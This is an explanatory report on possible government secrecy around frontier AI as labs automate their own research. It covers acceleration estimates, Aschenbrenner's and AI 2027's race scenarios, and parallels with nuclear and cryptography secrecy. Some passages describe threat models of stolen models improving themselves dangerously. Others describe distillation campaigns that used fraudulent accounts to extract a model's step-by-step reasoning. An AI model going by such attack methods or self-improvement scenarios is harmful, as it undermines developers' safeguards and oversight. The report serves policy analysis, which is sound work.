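# Government pressure for secrecy around frontier AI as AI research is automated

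## What secrecy would mean, and how far AI research is automated

The companies that build the most capable AI now use their own models to help build the next ones. Once those models speed up AI research, a government might come to regard the strongest AI as a security asset, like a new weapon or code-breaking method. It would then have a reason to make the companies hold back their best models. If it did, people outside the companies could buy, test and argue about only older versions.

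A frontier lab is a company that trains models whose capabilities are at or near the best in the world. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in computer files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Customers normally send requests to the lab's computers and get answers back, which lets the lab sell the use of a model without giving out its weights.

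Between the end of training and public release, a model is internal, meaning that only the lab's staff can use it. The internal-public gap is the distance, in months or in capability, between a lab's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Some gap always exists because labs test models before selling them. The gap can also widen without government involvement, so a wide gap is weak evidence of state pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that on November 30 he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

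### Four things to keep secret

A lab can hide that a model exists, because outsiders cannot watch a training run. When Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of its next run from November to January, Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one.

Restricting access to a model is different from keeping it secret, because the public may know all about a model and still be unable to use it. Under a staged release, the lab gives the model first to chosen partners and only later, or never, to everyone else.

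Labs already guard their models' weights and methods for commercial reasons, except for open-weight models, which anyone may download. The methods include "algorithmic secrets", which are unpublished techniques that let a lab train a better model with the same computing power.

Finally, a government can test a model and keep the findings to itself. It may classify them, which legally restricts them to people with security clearance, even while the model is on sale to the public.

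These kinds of secrecy have different effects on the gap between the models developers use internally and those available to the public. Secrecy about access widens the gap directly, as does secrecy about a model's existence, since people can't buy a model they don't know about. Secrecy about weights or test results need not widen it. A state could guard every data centre and classify every evaluation while the public continued to use the newest model through a browser.

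### Degrees of pressure

Governments can also push more or less hard. Ordered by how much choice the lab keeps, the possibilities run roughly like this:

1. Request: officials ask a lab to delay a release or to narrow it. The lab may refuse, though a company that wants federal contracts or export licences may not feel free to.
2. Security mandate: the government requires the lab to protect its weights, methods, buildings and staff access to a set standard. The lab still decides what it sells and to whom.
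3. Access list: officials decide who may use a model, by nationality, by employer or by name. The lab still owns the model and trains the next one.
4. Classification: the government marks the model or its methods as secret. Staff need clearances, and public sale ends.
5. Classified state project: the government directs the training itself, in secure facilities, whether or not it owns the company.

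The voluntary review of models before release and the June export order against Anthropic's models, both American measures from 2026, belong on this scale. The list is ordered by coercion, which is a poor guide to how much information is kept from the public. For example, a voluntary request for secrecy that a lab honours for six months keeps more from the public than a strict mandate about locks and background checks.

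### How much of the research AI does

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of designing, coding and testing new AI systems. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* uses a looser definition that covers any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, which would include a chatbot fixing a typing error in a training script. The paper came out of a workshop that CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, hosted in July 2025. The other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that today's AI cannot do this but may be able to in the near future.

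On September 6, 2026, OpenAI claimed to have reached a point between these extremes. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its main figure measures the use of coding agents, which are programs that write and run code over many steps without a person typing each one. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time.

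However, hours of agent running time measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. OpenAI's other data suggest that they could replace few. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

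Anthropic tried a different measure eleven days later, based on work by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had divided a frontier lab's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It called this a first attempt, built from a literature review and brainstorming. In Anthropic's version, level 3 means AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", means AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5 no human takes part. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

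Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so it was assessing its own work. The line between close direction and supervision is also a matter of judgement. A modest change in how staff assign tasks could move a lot of work from one category to the other, which may explain some of the jump from 1% to 26%.

Neither company's figure measures how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger, but the index doesn't measure it. The general reason, according to OpenAI, is that as agents take over the tasks that are easy to automate, those that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time and, along with the supply of computing power, come to determine how fast research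 goes.

### How much faster the research goes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards as its models grow more capable, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation rather than more computing power or other inputs. The threshold bears directly on secrecy because Anthropic plans, by the time it is reached, to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains.

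In August the company reported that its models had not reached the threshold. Outsiders had little reason to trust its evidence on such matters. In May METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that assesses AI risk and employs Cotra, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence either way. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

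Anthropic then let METR's researchers spend eleven weeks, up to the end of October, examining training data, computing budgets and test scores for unreleased models and interviewing staff. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence so far on the speed of automated research at any lab. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess, though very uncertain, was that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of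 the acceleration.

The true figure may be lower. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff polls on Slack gave individual speed-ups of up to 12 times, but METR treated them as very weak evidence. According to the Washington think tank IFP, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August.

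Part of that last discrepancy may come from the gap between internal and public models. 80,000 Hours notes that METR had scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in its documentation for a smaller released model, Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the unreleased models in its data. People who can test only released models will be late to detect an acceleration.

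Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the METR report that METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the strongest public finding on automated research. The redactions are also a clear case of a lab choosing to keep its methods secret.

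On November 9, Anthropic published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, for Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Cotra had already read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

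### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubled pace could be a single step up, after which progress continues at the new rate. It could also be the early part of a curve that keeps steepening, as each better model does more to produce the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what separates the two. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress even if the lab adds no people and no computing power. In their model it happens when the product of three numbers exceeds one:

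return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. For the return to research they use 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research inputs behind it have both roughly tripled each year. For the response of capability to better algorithms they use about 6.5, based on studies of how capability rises with computing power. Capability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The middle number then has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, which means that a one-point rise on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

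Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own gains that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop amplifies progress but does not sustain itself. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. They also think the 9% figure has been rising. Their paper appeared on September 15, seven weeks before METR's findings.

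Even a loop that passed the test might later fail it. AI could speed up the parts of model training where results are easy to check, leaving the other parts to limit overall progress. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI labour can at most double that efficiency. Human judgement, computing power for experiments and data could each become a bottleneck. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but that it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the assessment.

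People who read the same evidence therefore reach very different conclusions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. IFP allows that even complete automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. The short timelines require the acceleration to compound, which is the step with the least public evidence.

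OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a step beyond the intern, by March 2028. Leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028, according to IFP, while a simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The 2028 date falls within the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

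## Why faster AI research could lead governments to want secrecy

A government that expects AI to take over AI research within a few years also has to consider who else might get hold of that AI. The best-known argument that this worry will end in state control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, in a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. Put as a list, and with distillation added, the argument runs:

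1. Automation makes each month of lead worth more, because a lab whose research runs faster gets further in a month.
2. A copied model is also a copied research workforce. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run thousands of copies and set them to work on the next model.
3. Capability leaks to rivals through theft, publication and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities.
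4. A large lead in AI has military value.
5. A state that sees all this will therefore restrict access.

"Access" in the last step could mean access to weights, research methods or products, and the earlier steps do not support all three equally.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the theft he fears most is China stealing the weights of a model that can do AI research, just before that model sets off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. China could immediately use the model to automate its own research, and the United States would lose its lead even if China had been far behind. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) extends the worry beyond theft by states, since any stolen model might go on to improve itself or other systems in dangerous ways.

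In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the labs needed to protect their methods sooner than their models' weights. Stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, would gain a thief little, but the labs were already developing the techniques behind its much stronger successors. He estimated that those techniques, if kept secret, could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he thought American chip export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs by perhaps a factor of three. He warned that without better security, the key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

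He claims that even a few months' lead in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could be militarily decisive. A lead of one or two years also lets the leader slow down to make its systems safe, whereas a lead of one or two months forces it to race.

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build such systems. He thinks the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs could well trigger it. He calls his main claim descriptive, though he also argues that a government project is the only sane option. He still expects companies to develop civilian uses of the technology once the world has stabilised, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

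### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) turns similar premises into a month-by-month story. A fictional American lab, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, each of which speeds up the research behind the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows some months behind. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises but is still a guess. The authors picked 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, so the order of events is more useful than the dates.

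| Month of 2027 | What the government does | What the public can use |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research |
| February | Adds security terms to OpenBrain's defence contract; after China steals Agent-2, adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team | Agent-2 stays internal |
| May | Requires security clearances for everyone working on the models | Agent-2 and Agent-3 stay internal |
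| July | Lets a release go ahead | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 |
| August | Tightens chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain staff, and draws up a plan to take other labs' data centres under the Defense Production Act | Agent-3-mini stays on sale |
| October | Joins OpenBrain's management through an Oversight Committee | People learn from a leak that Agent-4 exists |

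Over these ten months the government restricts staff, networks and chip exports, but it never orders OpenBrain to withdraw a model from customers. OpenBrain itself decides to hold back Agent-2, citing the model's dangers, though it actually wants to concentrate on its own research. It releases Agent-3-mini because other American labs have just released strong models. In this story, a large gap opens between OpenBrain's internal and public models with almost no government pressure to limit sales, and competition partly closes it.

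In a later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, three American labs are nearly tied for the lead. When China steals a model, the White House again responds by adding military and intelligence staff, this time at all three labs.

### What a lead is worth

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference on its capability index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese labs, so the figure can stand in for the lag of a Chinese rival. The lead can then be converted into months of progress at the ordinary pace, without AI help:

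lead in calendar months × research speed-up = months of ordinary progress

With a speed-up of 2, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a four-month lead equals eight months of research at the ordinary pace. With a speed-up of 5, it equals 20 months. *AI 2027* puts the speed-up at about 5 in June 2027. In its scenario, AI has by then made algorithms improve ten times faster, but computing power, which supplies about half of all progress, is still growing at its usual rate.

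A rival working at the ordinary pace would need those 20 months to reach the leader's current position. Stealing the weights would erase that lead by giving the rival the leader's current model, so a successful theft would save it 20 months of work instead of four.

Aschenbrenner uses similar reasoning to defend security rules that slow American labs by 10%. In the example, a 10% slowdown takes away two of the 20 months. If the rules reliably prevented theft of the weights, they would be worth the lost two months whenever the chance of theft without them was above one in ten.

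The example makes three doubtful assumptions: that the speed-up is constant, that the rival has not automated its own research, and that the thief has enough computing power to use the model.

In *AI 2027*, the speed-up in algorithmic progress rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 in September 2027, which would make a short lead equivalent to years of progress at the earlier pace. But the speed-up could stay small. At 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, a four-month lead is equivalent to just over five months, and automation adds little to any existing case for secrecy. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. METR's findings have since made an acceleration more credible, but they fall far short of a speed-up of 5.

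If a rival also automates, the size of the leader's lead depends heavily on when. If the rival can automate only once its models are as good as the leader's were when the leader automated, it starts four months late. By then the leader is 20 months of ordinary progress ahead, and the gap stays at that size. If both automate on the same day, the rival is only four months of ordinary progress behind. At five times the speed, it can make that much progress in about 24 days, so stealing the weights would save it less than a month.

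The rival is more likely to start late if each lab depends on its own models, and more likely to start at the same time as the leader if it can rent the leader's best model, or something close to it, over the internet. In the second case, a government that wanted to preserve the lead would have a reason to care who the leader's customers are.

A thief's computing power limits what it gains from stealing a model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February and briefly matches OpenBrain's models. It then falls behind again, and in August it is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Chip export controls therefore protect part of a lead even after the weights are stolen, and they do not require a lab to withhold anything from the American public.

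The starting figure of four months is uncertain too. *How far behind are open models* suggests that open models' lag is almost twice as long as public benchmarks indicate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. These comparisons also leave out the internal models that would matter most to a government.

### How capability leaks

The right protection depends on the kind of leak. Ending public access does little to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, because customers never hold them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 even though OpenBrain has never released it. Preventing theft means guarding data centres, networks and staff. Selling access to the public adds more servers to guard, because those that answer requests also hold copies of the weights. Aschenbrenner wants them guarded as heavily as the servers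 used for training, which would make public access more expensive but isn't a reason to end it.

Methods are harder to guard than model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that a lab can keep its weights in one secure place, whereas its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic because he thinks only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of any given breakthrough. Labs can protect their methods by running background checks, limiting who knows what, and not discussing the methods in public, and customers can still use the resulting model. According to Aschenbrenner, the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024.

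Distillation is different because it works through the product itself. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it to a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) contains the most detailed accusation. In February the company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek sometimes prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produced data for training models to reason. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within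 24 hours of its release.

OpenAI also told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. In June Anthropic sent a letter accusing operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, according to a Reuters report described by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The Russian site vc.ru puts the number of accounts involved at 25,000 in *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*. On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

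Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Chinese officials have dismissed the charges in general terms. In July, Liu Bin of the Foreign Ministry called some countries' emphasis on distillation wrong and unproductive, vc.ru reports. On September 9, China's Commerce Ministry replied to a joint advisory from several US agencies, saying that the allegations were groundless and that American companies use the same technique. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

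Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, so the Commerce Ministry's point about industry practice does not address the charge of fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) also described the line between theft and standard practice as blurred. Anthropic has published only a summary of its evidence, which consists of internet addresses, account data and similar records. It also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these labs and supports chip export controls. It claims that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but how many months of work they saved cannot be determined from the number of exchanges. A government would need to know that before restricting sales on these grounds.

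It is similarly unclear whether Aschenbrenner's warning about leaks came true. The 24-month period it covered ended in June 2026. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. A lag of about four months could mean that the secrets leaked, that distillation narrowed the gap, or that Chinese researchers found comparable methods themselves.

If distillation does save rivals a lot of time, the obvious response is to stop selling to them, but a ban by nationality achieves little unless the lab can tell who its customers are. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, yet the labs it accused got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests. Anthropic responded by improving detection, tightening checks on some types of account, sharing information with other labs,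 and working to make outputs less useful for distillation. Ordinary customers can still use the newest model under these measures.

A government that thought such measures were failing could go further and delay the release, since nobody outside a lab can distil a model they can't query. The campaigns Anthropic described focused on coding, reasoning and using software tools, which automated research also needs.

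The risk of misuse gives a government another reason to limit who can use a model, even if it has no rival. A public model might help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Here too, a lab can try safeguards before it withholds the model. In *AI 2027*, outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini and find that it could then help amateurs design a biological weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway because the safeguards hold as long as the model stays on the company's servers, so the public can use it safely only if the company keeps the weights secure.

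### Military value and the comparison with electricity

There is no direct evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim about a decisive lead, because it concerns superintelligence, which does not yet exist. With weaker systems, leading on benchmarks does not automatically give a country a military advantage, because its armed forces still have to build the AI into weapons, planning and supply. Even in *AI 2027*, the Defense Department's bureaucracy slows that work.

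Hacking is the clearest exception, because an attacker can use the model's output almost immediately. Officials in *AI 2027* are most interested in how thousands of copies of Agent-2 could search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. But defenders can use the same ability to find and fix the weaknesses first if they have access to the model. The military value of a hacking model is therefore a reason to keep it from potential attackers and to get it to defenders quickly.

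The writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a broader objection in July 2024. He accepted that AI would become able to automate all intellectual work and be essential to military competition, but he denied that state control followed. He considered nuclear weapons an outlier. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project to monopolise it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet also have military uses, and governments mostly buy them like any other customer. They keep the last few stages of weapons production secret and leave the industries that supply them open.

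On this view, AI is a general input, like electricity, and becomes militarily useful only when someone combines it with particular tools, data and plans. Tabarrok supported the point with figures that Aschenbrenner himself had cited. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while Devin, a coding agent that adds software around a model, solved 14% to 23%. If much of the value comes from what users add, an army can keep its additions secret while everyone else buys the same model.

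That is a good reason to doubt that a state would need to monopolise ordinary AI models, but it is a weaker one for a model that automates AI research. The software around a model is cheap to rebuild compared with the cost of training the model, and a rival lab needs no military secrets to use a stolen model to develop its successor. Electricity also can't be copied in this way. A spy who stole the plans of a power station would still have to build one, whereas stolen weights run in any data centre with enough suitable chips. Tabarrok's objection still leaves a case for secrecy, but mainly for protecting the weights and methods of research models rather than for stopping their sale.

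### Whether a state would choose secrecy

Even a government that accepted every earlier step could instead restrict chip exports, pay for better security, buy early access for its own agencies or negotiate with its rivals. Secrecy can also shrink the lead it is meant to protect. In *AI 2027*, the President considers nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027 but decides against it after advisers from the technology industry warn that he would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". When the government later demands clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreign staff and people with suspect political views. OpenBrain can bear the loss only because AI already does so much of the work, so a lab that still depended on foreign researchers would suffer more.

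*Against Aschenbrenner* disputes the idea that the facts alone compel governments to act. It draws on securitisation theory, an approach in international relations which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when influential people succeed in presenting it as one. On this view, Aschenbrenner is helping to create the response he claims only to predict. The paper also argues that he gives too little thought to a pause in development and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. If the theory is right, secrecy is less inevitable than he suggests. But governments could also impose it on weak evidence, because officials might act on a persuasive story about a race before anyone had shown that a lead of a few months mattered much.

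A government also has to notice the acceleration, and much of the evidence for it is inside the labs. In *AI 2027*, officials easily dismiss a two- or threefold research speed-up as equivalent to hiring good assistants. They recognize what is happening only in August 2027, when algorithmic progress is about 25 times faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a speed-up of about two times, is still in the range those fictional officials ignore. A proven theft would be harder to dismiss, and both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* expect one to bring the government in.

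## How governments made nuclear physics and cryptography secret

The United States has tried before to stop research with military uses from spreading. The two cases most like AI are nuclear physics and cryptography, the science of codes. Physicists began withholding their results before the government asked them to, but cryptographers fought the government for the right to publish.

### The physicists' restraint

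In January 1939, physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that each split would release more neutrons, which would split more nuclei in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

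Fermi's group nevertheless agreed in March to delay its papers, and Szilard's circle proposed a wider scheme to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Leading British physicists agreed.

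Joliot refused. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared that his team would lose funding for nuclear power if others published first. Weart adds that a mistaken American press release had convinced the French that the main result was already out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in an American journal. In April the French published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons, and its publication helped start government-backed nuclear research in Britain and Germany.

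By the spring of 1940 the war had changed many physicists' minds about secrecy. Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to act, but an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him sensitive papers before printing them. A small committee of physicists decided which to hold back, and Breit told the editors that he expected to publish those papers eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. The scheme was voluntary and stopped almost all American publication on fission within weeks.

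One result withheld that spring was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The number was low enough for carbon to work as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so the chain reaction can continue. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding a single number can matter a great deal, but here it mattered because the number would have corrected the Germans' mistake.

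Foreign scientists could also draw conclusions from the lack of publications. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that nuclear papers had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

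### The Manhattan Project and its spies

In 1942 the US Army took charge of work on the atomic bomb, which became known as the Manhattan Project. The Army vetted staff, fenced off sites, censored letters and told people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. The project cost $2 billion. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a peak workforce of 125,310 and estimates that about half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the employees knew they were building an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of his book on nuclear secrecy.

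Those barriers hindered research. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, told the project's head, General Leslie Groves, that progress required scientists to talk across specialities. Oppenheimer won the argument, and the leaders of the research divisions at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, met regularly to share problems and results.

Secrecy also protected the project from American politicians. By Groves's count, officials had formally told only seven congressmen about the bomb as the work neared success. President Roosevelt did not tell his vice-president, Harry Truman. The project's leaders worried, among other things, that Congress would consider the project a waste of money and cut its funding. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, secrecy's overwhelming advantage was that it let the leaders make decisions with little concern for ordinary politics.

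The project leaked anyway. Its investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the official history summarised in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. Groves's security force caught no spies at Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), although the laboratory's own history page, *Spies*, names three who worked there. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, arrived with the British scientific mission and gave a Soviet courier sketches of the plutonium bomb.

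The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Historians disagree about how much spying helped. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that it saved Soviet scientists about two years. Wellerstein argues that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without it. He calls the American secrecy system "at best" a form of "security theatre" and thinks treaties and export controls on hard-to-make components did more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

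These positions are closer than they sound. Saving a rival two years matters in an arms race, even if the rival would have succeeded eventually. But the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible, and any country that wanted a bomb still needed a large industry to produce the uranium or plutonium.

### Secret from birth

After the war, some American officials wanted to control uranium instead of information. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed this, arguing that ore and factories are much harder to hide than facts. Congress chose to control information, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This data stayed secret unless a new Atomic Energy Commission decided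 it was safe to publish.

According to Restricted Data's *About the blog*, the word "all" covered information even if the government had not created it or judged it dangerous. A physicist with no government job and no access to official documents could therefore create a state secret by working something out, which is why people call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could bring life imprisonment or death.

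The rule worked badly once nuclear technology had civilian customers. By 1953 President Eisenhower was promoting nuclear power, and the government wanted American companies and friendly countries to build reactors. But a gas centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Officials spent years arguing with companies and allies over which knowledge they could use, and Shapin describes the resulting policy as ultimately incoherent.

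The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government went to court to block publication. The defendants maintained that the information was already public. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explained that under the government's "born classified" theory, it did not have to show that anyone had leaked anything.

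In March 1979, Judge Warren ordered *The Progressive* not to publish the technical details in an article about the hydrogen bomb (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about AI secrets and the time they could save a rival. Warren also reasoned that a court could later correct a mistake about press freedom but not one that led to nuclear war.

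The order failed in September, when another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. The Justice Department dropped its case a day later, The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. By then the magazine had spent $150,000 on lawyers. It published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional, and the government classified privately generated nuclear information again in 2001.

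### The fight over cryptography

For decades most advanced American work on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at MIT soon found a practical way to do it. British government codebreakers had made the same discoveries by 1974. They kept them secret until 1997, but this did not stop outsiders from finding the methods within a few years.

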